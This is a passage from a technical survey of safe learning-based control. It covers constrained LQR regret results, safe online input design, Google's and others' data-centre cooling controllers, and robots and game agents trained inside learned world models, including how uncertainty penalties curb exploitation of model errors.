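It also needs restarts, because the guarantee in the example covers only one step. From (2, 3) the plant would move on to (2, 5), far outside the safe region, so someone has to stop the plant after each measurement and place it at the next starting point.

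Longer runs require fewer restarts. If each run must be safe for two steps, about n/2 runs are usually enough, and if it must be safe forever, one run usually is. But safety forever requires every matrix in the initial set to describe a plant that does not diverge by itself, since a diverging plant would eventually leave any bounded region.

Dean and colleagues' method works from one given starting state, whereas this one finds all the safe starting states and uses each result immediately. But it has no performance goal, and the system does no useful work while the engineer collects the data. The method shows that a safe experiment may have to proceed in stages, but it doesn't show that learning has to take place during operation.

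### Redesigning the controller during the run

One way to make Dean and colleagues' method learn while controlling is to refit the model periodically and redesign the controller each time. This is difficult because switching between two controllers can be unsafe even when each is safe on its own.

The plant x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) + w(t) has disturbances of at most 1, a state limit of 5 and an input limit of 1. Applying no input is safe, because the state never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The controller u = −0.6x is also safe if it runs from the start, because it keeps the state within 1.25 and the input within 0.75. But if the engineer switches from no input to u = −0.6x when the state is 5, the new controller applies an input of −3, which violates the input limit.

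*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) solves this by changing the controller only gradually and tightening the limits slightly to allow for the change. The algorithm learns during one uninterrupted run. It needs bounded disturbances and an initial set of models that includes the true one and is small enough for a single linear controller to stabilise every model in it. Under these and some technical conditions, it respects all the limits with high probability. Its regret against the best safe linear controller for the known plant grows at most as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

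Without limits, regret grows as √T. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, compared with 10,000 with limits. The rate is probably worse with limits because the cost is no longer flat near the best controller. If a controller must keep a distance from the limit proportional to its model error, it also loses performance in proportion to that error, which gives T^(2/3) in the earlier calculation for a separate test.

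### When the limit helps the learner

Limits can also make learning easier. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study plants with one state and one input. They limit the expected next state, ax + bu, and show that a suitable limit keeps the actual state in a safe region for the whole run with high probability.

The two plants from the earlier example, one with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and the other with a = 1.6 and b = 1.5, respond identically to u = −0.8x. In both, the expected next state is 0.4x. If the expected next state must stay between −1 and 1, the controller can follow this rule only while x is between −2.5 and 2.5. If a large disturbance pushes the state to 4, the rule would apply −3.2 and leave the expected next state at 1.6, above the limit. An input of −3.8 would bring it down to exactly 1 on the first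 plant and 0.7 on the second. This input is safe on both plants, and because it departs from the usual rule, the response helps identify which plant is being controlled.

Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" because the best safe controller would also have to push harder here, even with a perfect model of the plant, so pushing harder adds nothing to the regret. If the model error falls as 1/√t without deliberate probing, and the loss at each step is proportional to that error, the total loss over T steps is about √T times a constant, which is the same rate as without safety limits.

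The effect depends on disturbances large enough for the limit to constrain the controller. If they never exceeded 1 in the example, the usual rule would keep the state within 1.67, so the controller would never have to depart from that rule. Schiffer and Janson prove a regret of order √T when the disturbances can be large enough, and of order T^(2/3) for a much wider class of disturbances. In the second paper of the same title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) obtain √T with a more complex algorithm, with regret measured against linear controllers that depart from their rule where a limit requires it. This comparison is more demanding than Li and colleagues', because the best safe controller that is linear everywhere can be far worse than the best safe controller overall.

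Their results cover one state and one input. For larger plants, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) also achieve √T regret in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, with Gaussian disturbances and chance constraints. Their algorithm first computes a controller using optimistic assumptions about the plant. It then moves this controller towards a known safe one until the result passes a pessimistic check.

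The chance constraint applies to each step separately, so with a permitted failure probability of 1%, a plant could break a limit about 100 times in 10,000 steps. Hutchinson and colleagues' survey of earlier work gives T^(2/3) as the best rate for larger plants with hard constraints. Their own algorithm has a better rate, but it still has to start with a controller that stabilises the plant and meets the limits with some room to spare.

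### Weighing control against information

The algorithms above are meant to have low regret over a long run, which says little about how the next input should divide its effort between control and learning. In *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, Liu and Khosravi (2026) make this choice explicit. At every step, their controller plans a short sequence of inputs that minimises

J − ωI

and applies the first one, as in MPC. J is the predicted control cost, here the squared difference between the output and a reference that the output should follow. I measures how informative the inputs will be, and it grows with their squared size. The weight ω sets the value of information relative to control.

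They assume that the plant is stable, so the effect of each input dies out. The output then depends almost entirely on the last few inputs:

y(t) = g₀u(t) + g₁u(t−1) + … + noise

The unknown numbers are the coefficients g₀, g₁ and so on. The oven loses 5% of its warmth every minute, so less than 1% of an input's effect remains after 100 minutes, and about 100 coefficients describe the oven well. The controller starts with a Gaussian distribution over the coefficients, usually a very wide one, and updates it with every measurement.

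Suppose there is only one coefficient, g, with an estimate of 1 and a variance of 0.36, and the output should be 1.5. If J is the expected squared error, the input that minimises J − ωI over a single step is

u = 1.5/(1 + 0.36 − ω)

With ω = 0, the input is 1.10, which is below the certainty-equivalence input of 1.5 because uncertainty in g makes the controller cautious. With ω = 0.36, the reward for information cancels the caution and the input is 1.5. With ω = 0.6, the input rises to 1.97 and the controller is probing.

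Suppose the safety limit is that the output must not exceed 4 for any g in the 95% range around the estimate, from −0.18 to 2.18. The largest safe input is then 4/2.18 = 1.84, so the controller has to reduce its probe from 1.97 to 1.84. If the measurement noise has variance 1 and the estimate stays at 1, this probe reduces the estimate's variance to 0.16. The range narrows to between 0.21 and 1.79, and inputs up to 2.23 become safe.

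### Making sure a safe plan always exists

Liu and Khosravi use two devices to ensure recursive feasibility.

The first is a set of possible coefficients that can only shrink. The controller adopts a new set only if it lies entirely inside the old one and still contains the true coefficients with the required probability. In the example, if the estimate had moved to 2, the new range would have extended from about 1.2 to 2.8. Part of that is outside the old range, so the controller would have kept the old range and waited for more data. A change in the estimates therefore cannot make a safe plan unsafe. The permitted failure probability also decreases with each update, so the total over an unlimited run stays below a level chosen in advance.

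The other device is a *terminal set* of recent input sequences, and every plan must end with a sequence in it. From any of these sequences, a simple backup rule can keep the inputs and outputs within their limits for every model still under consideration. At the next step, the controller can always form a safe plan by dropping the first input of its old plan, which it has already applied, and adding one from the backup rule at the end. Liu and Khosravi prove that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. As the set of models shrinks, the terminal set can grow, which gives the controller more freedom.

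A controller rewarded for gaining information may still never learn all the coefficients, because it can keep applying large inputs that reveal the same combination of them. Liu and Khosravi therefore describe a version that adds a small bounded random signal to each input, as Dean and colleagues do, and tightens the limits to make room for it. They prove that the remaining uncertainty then falls to zero, provided the true coefficients stay inside the shrinking sets.

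### What the simulations show

In their larger simulation, Liu and Khosravi used a reference wave for the output that rose to 240, above the safety limit of 200. The coefficients were initially very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8 around a mean of 1. Tracking was poor at first because the controller was exploring and had to allow for many possible models of the plant. Once there were more measurements than coefficients, the set of models shrank markedly and tracking improved. In the run they show, the controller held the output below the limit when the reference rose above 200, and resumed tracking when the reference fell back.

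They repeated the simulation with 200 noise sequences for each of two versions of J. The controller that minimised the expected error learned faster than the one that minimised the worst error over all remaining models, because the worst-case version applied more conservative inputs, which were less informative. This resembles the turn-off effect, although here caution slowed learning without stopping it.

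The worst-case version is also slow to compute. In a smaller test with two coefficients, the exact planning problem took about 27 seconds to solve on average, while a convex approximation took 0.26 seconds. The approximation was least accurate at the beginning, when exploration mattered most, and improved during the run.

Liu and Khosravi emphasise that their method needs no informative initial data and no known stabilising controller. It still needs prior knowledge, because its safety guarantee assumes that the initial distribution describes the true coefficients correctly. If an engineer chooses that distribution overconfidently, the initial set of possible coefficients may not contain the true ones.

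The method depends even more on the assumption that the plant is stable. The noise in the equation is measurement error and does not affect the plant's state, so a plant at rest stays at rest as long as the input is zero. The controller therefore has a safe action, zero input, before it takes any measurements. It has no such action for the plant with a = 1.2, whose state diverges without control. An engineer would first have to stabilise that plant with another controller, and designing one requires the prior knowledge that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

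## Cooling a Google data centre: a few hours of restricted experiments

Unlike the plant with a = 1.2, a data centre's cooling system is stable, and engineers already know a safe input for it. Temperatures normally settle when fan speeds and valve positions are fixed, and engineers can cool the room at any time, at some expense, by running the fans fast and letting in plenty of cold water. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google tried the learn-first approach on a large working server floor. They ran random experiments for three hours, fitted a linear model and handed control to a controller based on it. This controller cost less to run than the existing ones. They also describe it as safe, but they don't report how often a temperature or pressure exceeded its limit during the experiments or afterwards.

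### The server floor

The servers stand in rows between cold and hot aisles. They take in air from the cold aisles and blow hot air into the hot aisles. Many dozens of air handling units draw in the hot air, cool it with chilled water and return it to the cold aisles. Each unit has two inputs, its fan speed and the opening of its water valve.

The temperature in the cold aisles has an upper limit because heat slows servers down and can damage them. The difference in air pressure between the aisles also has an upper limit, which keeps cool air flowing over the servers with little use of their own fans. The cheapest way to run the floor is just below both limits. The controller can measure but not change the main disturbances, which are the heat from the servers and the temperature of the incoming water.

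Before the experiment, each unit had its own *PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller*, a common type in industry. It computes the input from the present error (the gap between a reading and its target), the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. It needs no model of the plant, but someone has to tune the weights of the three terms by hand. Google's PID controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. They did not regulate the cold aisles directly, because temperatures there respond slowly and depend on several units. Since the controllers worked independently, some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, and a supervisory program had to rebalance them. According to Lazic and colleagues, setting up such a system on a new floor typically takes weeks.

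### Three hours of random walks

During the experiment, every fan and valve followed its own random walk. Every 30 seconds, a program drew a random change v between −Δ and Δ and set the new input to

u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v))

The formula keeps the input inside a preset range. If the top of the range is 80%, a fan is at 79.6% and the change drawn is +0.7 points, the fan stops at 80%. Lazic and colleagues took the ranges from historical data and limited the size of each change because large jumps can wear out the equipment. Even with changes of at most one percentage point, a fan typically moves about 6 points in an hour, slowly enough for the temperatures to follow.

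The model is the familiar linear equation with a longer memory:

x(t+1) = A₁x(t) + … + A₅x(t−4) + B₁u(t) + … + B₅u(t−4) + C d(t)

Here x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan and valve settings, and d the measured disturbances. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the last two and a half minutes.

Three hours of data contain only 360 steps. A floor with 50 units would have 100 inputs, and their last five values alone would give 500 unknown coefficients for each predicted temperature, more than the data could determine. Lazic and colleagues reduced this number by using the building's layout. In their model, the temperature at each point in a cold aisle depends directly only on the six nearest units, and many places share the same coefficients because the rows are alike. The method began with a model that predicted no change, but it relied on considerable knowledge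 about which parts of the floor affect each other.

### The controller and its costs

The controller uses MPC. Every 30 seconds it searches for the future inputs that minimise the sum of

q (x − x_target)² + r (u − u_min)²

over all readings, inputs and steps of the plan. The first term keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, and the second saves power and water. The plan has to respect the range of each input and the cap on each change, but it contains no hard limit on temperature or pressure. The distance from those limits depends on where the engineers set the targets. The controller also relies on certainty equivalence, although frequent replanning corrects some of the model's errors.

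After control begins, the program continues to update the model, but only with readings that differ from the model's prediction by more than twice the typical error. This is to prevent readings from steady operation from outweighing the more informative ones.

To test whether the random experiment was necessary, Lazic and colleagues trained two other models, one on a week of logs from the PID controllers and the other on three hours of data from a certainty-equivalence controller that kept refitting its model without deliberate exploration. Each of the three models then controlled the floor for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use, and cover only readings close to both targets.

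| Data used to fit the model | Readings close to both targets | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| One week of PID logs | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| Three hours of refitting without exploration | 87.9% | 140.4 |

On the NIPS review page for *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer objects that the incoming water temperature differed considerably between the tests. The published version partly addresses this by grouping the data by water temperature and server load. The exploration model was the cheapest in all four groups, and the model fitted without exploration was the most expensive. Each model was tested for only one day, so some of the differences could still be due to chance.

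The comparison with the PID controllers was also short, with one day of MPC against a week of PID control. When the water was cool and the load low, PID had the lower cost, 95.3 against 106.4 for MPC. When the water was warm and the load high, MPC reduced the cost from 187.8 to 128.7. Overall, MPC reduced the quadratic cost by 18% but the dollar cost by only 6%. A second version, which controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, cut the dollar cost by about 9%. Lazic and colleagues attribute this to coordinating all the units and to running the floor at slightly higher temperatures and pressures. Some of the saving therefore came from a smaller safety margin, which is reasonable if the controller is accurate enough to need less margin.

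### Why steady logs are a poor teacher

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the experiment but produced a worse controller. As with LQR, good control had made the data uninformative. Suppose the temperature of a room is

T = 20 + 2L − V

where L is the server load and V is the valve opening, both in convenient units. A perfect controller sets V = 2L, and the temperature is always 20. The logs fit this equation, but they fit T = 20 equally well, and also T = 20 − 2L + V, in which opening the valve heats the room. A longer log doesn't help, because load and valve always move together.

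An imperfect controller can be even more misleading. If it sets V = L, the temperature is 20 + L, or 20 + V. An engineer without a record of the load would see the room warm by one degree for each unit of valve opening, even though each unit cools it by one degree.

Google's logs had a similar problem. Because the PID controllers kept the leaving air at a fixed offset from the incoming water, a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone and learn nothing about the valves. When temperatures hardly change, a model that always predicts no change looks accurate. A random walk avoids both problems because the inputs no longer depend on the load or the temperatures.

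The third model's high cost shows the difference between adaptive and dual control in practice. Refitting during operation produced a wider range of inputs than the logs contained, but it involved no deliberate probing.

### What kept the experiment safe

One reviewer described the method as always safe, while another asked whether the team monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration or only limited the size of each change. The paper describes the ranges and the caps on changes, but no temperature at which the experiment would have stopped.

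Restricting each input to a range doesn't rule out dangerous combinations of inputs. In the logs, every fan may have run at its lowest speed at some point, but never all of them at once. Independent random walks make such combinations rare, though. If each of the six units near a cold aisle spends a tenth of its time close to its minimum, all six are there together only a millionth of the time.

The slow response of the temperatures also helped. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) uses a simplified model of one Google cooling unit in which the slowest deviations shrink by about 10% every 30 seconds. At that rate, half the effect of a new setting takes more than three minutes to appear. This leaves time to correct a bad setting, although the temperature may keep rising for a while afterwards.

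The PID controllers presumably remained available, so engineers could have switched back to them, but the paper describes neither a fallback procedure nor human supervision. The floor could probably also tolerate small mistakes, since an aisle half a degree too warm for ten minutes is unlikely to destroy a server.

Google's team protected the experiment in practice by relying on ranges that had worked before, but they had no proof that it was safe. Dean and colleagues' method for constrained plants would have required error bounds on the initial model and a calculation covering every plant within those bounds.

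### Growing a safe region around one known input

Lu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the live experiment, had proposed a way to calculate the range. They start with one combination of inputs that is safe when applied continuously, such as a high fan speed with plenty of water. They then look for the largest ball around it (a circle, if there are two inputs) within which every sequence of inputs keeps the temperature below its limit for the next 20 steps.

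The calculation resembles the one for the oven's safe power, but with several states. Least squares gives an estimate of A and B and a bound on its error. For a circle of a given size, a program searches for the model within that bound and the inputs within the circle that give the highest temperature. If that temperature is acceptable, the program doubles the radius. Once a circle fails, the program narrows down the largest radius that passes. The engineers then apply random inputs from the circle. The new data reduce the error bound, so the circle can grow. The program can also pick points on the edge of a safe circle and grow new circles around them.

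Testing whole sequences serves the same purpose as recursive feasibility in MPC. Lu and colleagues show why it is necessary with an example in which the input acts with a delay. The temperature starts at 0.5, and its limit is 1. At each step, the new temperature is half the old one plus whatever the input added to a second state one step earlier. After an input of 1, the temperature first drops to 0.25, but at the following step it rises to 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, above the limit, whatever the controller does in the meantime.

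In tests on the simulated cooling unit, with five states and two inputs, the circle shrank to the known safe input alone when the possible error in the model exceeded about 2.15% of the model's overall size. The possible error is larger than that at the start, so the algorithm also needs a small initial radius that engineers already know to be safe, which is a stronger requirement than one safe input.

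After 20,000 samples, exploration with up to 14 circles reduced the error bound to 0.0224, compared with 0.0305 for a single circle. The actual errors were four to five times smaller, at 0.0045 and 0.0075. Collecting 20,000 samples from one unit would take about 166 hours, but Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre can explore with many units at once. With 56 identical units, this would take three hours, the same length as the live experiment.

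The safety guarantee has two weaknesses. In the simulations, it covered only the expected temperature. If random noise is equally likely to raise or lower the temperature, then when the expected temperature is exactly at the limit, the actual temperature will exceed it half the time. The search for the worst case is also approximate, so a circle that passes the test may contain a dangerous sequence that the program missed. Lu and colleagues derived a formula that avoids this problem but found it too cautious to be useful.

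### Learning from logs after all

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a controller entirely on recorded data. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it to control cooling in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, although the Google result makes the method look unpromising for data centres. They had about 20 months of logs from one room and 15 from the other, roughly 320,000 samples in total at five-minute intervals. They acknowledge that the data cover a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers produced them.

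Their method compensates for this in several ways. Like the Google model, it uses the layout of the room to decide which sensors and cooling units can affect each other. It also requires the learned dynamics to be consistent when time runs backwards, as the basic laws of physics are, which rules out many models that fit the logs by accident. During training, a penalty discourages the controller from straying far from the recorded actions. The PID controllers may also have helped. They often overshoot, according to Zhan and colleagues, and the resulting fluctuations would provide some of the excitation that a steadier controller suppresses.

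The training objective penalizes high temperatures but does not forbid them, so most of the protection came from how Zhan and colleagues introduced the controller. They first evaluated candidate controllers on recorded data and inspected their proposed actions without applying them. The operator then let the best candidates control four cooling units in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest. After these trials succeeded, the number rose to six units and finally to all ten or eleven. The system also averaged each command with the previous four to prevent sudden changes.

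Zhan and colleagues ran the experiments for over 2,000 hours between January and December 2024 and observed no violation of the 25 °C limit in the cold aisles. This is much better evidence than a single day, but if violations occurred at random, it would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 670 hours or so.

The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' fell by 14 to 21%. In the first room, it dropped from about 4.4% to 3.4% at best. This ratio excludes the chillers that supply the cold water, which matters because the controller saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power use by 27%. Zhan and colleagues found no significant difference in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water before and after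 the change, but they did not include the chillers' energy use in that check.

Several controllers were also compared on a small test installation with 22 servers, under a stricter temperature limit of 22 °C. Two other reinforcement learning methods used less energy but were poor at keeping the temperature below the limit. One of them was an offline method, which shows that avoiding experiments during training doesn't make the finished controller safe.

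### Other ways to reach a live plant

Learning can also continue during operation. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a program that did this in a university's cooling plant and a mixed-use commercial building. The program retrained its neural networks every day on all the data collected so far. At each decision it considered 100,000 possible actions, discarded those it predicted would violate a constraint, and chose from the rest, sometimes deliberately exploring. To allow for prediction errors, it trained several networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

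Luo and colleagues could not guarantee limits on future temperatures, so their limits hold only if the predictions are correct. But the building's management system checked every action and could change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the program returned control to the conventional controller when it found no safe action. The program and the conventional controller alternated from day to day, which made the comparison fairer than Google's. The energy savings were about 9% and 13%.

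A physics simulator can replace the risky experiments. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that learned by trying actions in a simulated building, starting from historical conditions, because learning online could have overheated the real one. The controller has set the airflow in one of Meta's data centre regions since 2021. It reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. By 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

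Evidence from live plants is still limited, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that this evidence has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. Operators are also becoming more sceptical. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They propose testing every controller in a *digital twin*, a simulation continually updated with measurements from the real plant. Their best controller used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and respected all temperature and humidity limits, but this result comes from the twin, not the data centre itself.

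The twin reproduced the plant's measured temperatures and power use to within 3% on average. Zhang and colleagues built it from physical laws and manufacturers' specifications, then calibrated it against historical data. But they note that routine operation produces data with little variety, so a twin can match it closely and still be wrong about settings the plant has never used.

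## Agents trained inside a learned model: errors the controller exploits

A digital twin relies on known physical laws. Nobody can write down such laws for everything that might happen on a cluttered kitchen table, so robotics researchers often train a neural network to predict the result of each action from recordings alone. They call this network a *world model*, a dynamics model whose state is usually a camera image or a compressed description of one.

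A controller can practise by trial and error inside a world model, or use the model for planning. When the recordings are fixed in advance, this is called *offline model-based reinforcement learning*, and it is the learn-first approach on a very large scale. Its simplest form relies on certainty equivalence, which worked well for linear plants once the model errors were small. But a neural network that is accurate in most situations can be badly wrong in a few, and a controller searching for high rewards tends to find them.

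### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included video, the players' actions and events in the game. Dreamer 4's task was to find a diamond, which requires gathering materials and making progressively better tools. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

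Hafner and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. They then extended it to imitate the contractors and to predict rewards for completing tasks. Finally, the controller practised inside this model. It started from a recorded moment and chose actions, and the model generated the frames that followed. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat actions that had turned out better than expected.

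Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour test games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games, so the true diamond rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 1.4%. A controller built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which imitated the contractors but did not practise inside a learned model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the model helped most with the hardest items.

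Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into others. These errors are serious because the next tool in the game depends on what the player is carrying.

### Planning and practising for real robots

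In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested a world model on physical robot arms. Their model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The network that computes these descriptions learned from over a million hours of internet video. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned how an arm's movements change the description from less than 62 hours of recordings of arms that people steered by remote control.

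An operator supplies a picture of the goal. The planner, a form of model predictive control (MPC), samples 800 possible movements, uses the model to predict the result of each, and samples again around the best ones. After ten rounds, it makes one movement and takes a new picture. The whole cycle takes about 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached a given position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a controller trained by imitation, succeeded at picking up and placing the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. In the pick-and-place tasks, the planner also received pictures of two intermediate steps, which may explain why its success rates were higher than for grasping alone.

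A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), needs only the final picture. It trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction errors fell predictably with more computation, and success on a real arm rose with model size. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object. Smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

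Other robots practise inside the model, as Dreamer 4 does. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a controller that imitated human demonstrations and improved it inside a video world model. A vision-language model classified each generated video as a success or failure at the task. They compared the improved controller with the original and with one that had practised in a conventional software simulator, running each on a real arm about 50 times per task.

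| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Practice in a software simulator | Practice in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The simulator included copies of these exact test scenes, whereas the practice tasks in the world model did not. This is good evidence that practice in a learned model can transfer to a physical robot, but it covers only four tabletop tasks.

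### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose a controller compares 100 actions, each really worth 10, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction for an action chosen beforehand is unbiased. But the controller chooses the action with the highest prediction, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations. The highest prediction therefore averages about 12.5, although the action is worth only 10. Searching more actions increases the overestimate, so with 10,000 actions the highest prediction averages about 13.9.

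In this example all the actions are equally good, so the controller is wrong only about how much its chosen action is worth. It can choose a worse action when the model predicts some actions more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar action is worth 10, and the error in its predicted value has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 99 actions are unfamiliar and worth 8 each, with a standard deviation of 1. Because the predictions for the unfamiliar actions are less accurate, the highest of them averages 10.5, and the controller picks one of these worse actions about 90% of the time.

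V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers 8,000 candidates for each movement. Similar movements probably have similar errors, so there are far fewer than 8,000 independent errors, but the effect remains. *WoVR* (2026), which describes another method for training robots in a world model, warns that reinforcement learning rewards a controller for exploiting systematic model errors instead of making real progress.

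*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two controllers, π and π′, such that π has the higher value in reality but π′ has the higher value in the model. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable if the set of possible controllers is rich enough. The exceptions are models that rank all the controllers exactly as reality does and degenerate cases in which every controller has the same value.

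This result is not always a problem in practice, because the two controllers may be almost equally good, or both so bad that no training process would end up with either. The paper therefore also studies a relaxed definition of safety with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which the model meets it.

### Small errors over many steps

A world model has to predict many steps in a row, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After k steps the error is

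0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. With L = 1, it reaches 0.4 after 40 steps, the maximum length of a practice run in World-Gymnast. With L = 1.1, it reaches 4.4 after the same 40 steps. As with the linear plants, whether a one-step error matters therefore depends on whether the plant damps or amplifies deviations. A robot's grip can amplify them strongly, because a finger a few millimetres off may miss the rim of a cup.

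Designers can limit this growth by keeping the predicted sequences short. Dreamer 4 starts each practice run from a recorded moment and simulates only a short stretch of the 24,000 actions. A separate estimate covers the rewards that would come after the run ends. Zholus and colleagues also train their model on its own earlier predictions, so it learns to continue from slightly wrong inputs.

In the reported comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one movement ahead, which limits how much its prediction errors compound. But picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere may require a movement that does not immediately bring the picture closer to the goal, so Assran and colleagues had to supply intermediate pictures as goals.

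Training also changes which states the controller visits. The recordings show what the contractors or human operators did, but a better controller will act differently. An unusual action is likely to lead to an unusual state, and the model then has to predict from that state. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed controller visits. A model can therefore have a small average error on recordings it did not train on and still be inaccurate for the controller trained inside it.

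Both main examples had this problem. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the recordings. Hafner and colleagues found that a model trained only on Minecraft's main world made poor predictions in the Nether, an underworld full of lava. They then added videos of the Nether and one other region, without records of the players' actions there. By one measure of image accuracy, this gave about three quarters of the benefit of adding complete records, so a model can learn something about dangerous places from other people's videos.

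### Penalising what the model does not know

In 2020, two methods tried to stop controllers from exploiting model errors. *MOPO* (2020) reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(x, u) = r(x, u) − λσ(x, u)

Here r is the predicted reward for applying input u in state x, σ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The controller then trains in the model with r̃ in place of r.

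In the example with one familiar and 99 unfamiliar actions, a penalty with λ = 2 lowers the familiar action's value from 10 to 9.8 and the highest prediction among the unfamiliar ones from 10.5 to 8.5 on average. The controller then picks an unfamiliar action less than 1% of the time instead of 90%. But if one unfamiliar action were really worth 11, its penalised value would average 9, so the controller would usually miss it.

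Kidambi and Netrapalli (2020), in *MOReL*, instead block uncertain actions by building a pessimistic copy of the model. The copy uses the model's prediction when the uncertainty of a state and action is below a threshold, and otherwise moves the run to an end state it can never leave. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a similar construction, notes that MOReL often attaches a large negative reward to this end state. A controller that practises in the copy therefore learns to stay with states and actions that the data cover well.

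Both methods have guarantees. With MOReL, a controller performs at least approximately as well in reality as it does in the pessimistic copy. MOPO's theorem implies that the learned controller does about as well as any controller that stays where the uncertainty is small. In Kidambi and Netrapalli's tests on widely used sets of recorded data, MOReL matched or exceeded the best earlier results.

The guarantees depend on a reliable estimate of σ, which designers usually derive from the predictions of several networks trained on the same data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's own tests used only the noise level that the networks predict. This choice is questionable because noise in the plant is different from ignorance about it. A die stays unpredictable however much data one has, while a rarely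 recorded action may have a regular effect that the networks haven't learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes a more natural measure, the disagreement between networks, which Luo and colleagues also used for cooling. This measure can fail too, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

λ is another weak point, because fixed recordings offer no direct way to check it against reality. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that with good uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen λ, MOPO should only improve on the controller that collected the data. In practice, MOPO often seems to fall short of expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

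### What came after the penalty

The penalty is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and applies the result to real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) applies a related idea to video world models by estimating how reliable each generated video is and giving unreliable ones less weight in training. It outperformed existing methods on simulated tasks, but its reliability estimate depends on hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds.

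Dreamer 4's training objective penalises the controller for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitates the contractors, and has no term for the model's uncertainty. The penalty keeps practice close to the recorded behaviour without requiring an estimate of the model's error, but it also discourages good strategies that no contractor used.

More recent work traces the problem to the training data. *VLAW* (2026) observes that world models tend to be over-optimistic because their training data mostly show successful demonstrations. A network trained on few examples of a robot dropping a cup may predict a firm grip whatever the fingers do. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, they selected successful sequences for learning to imitate but not for learning the dynamics, to avoid a similar problem they call "optimistic generations".

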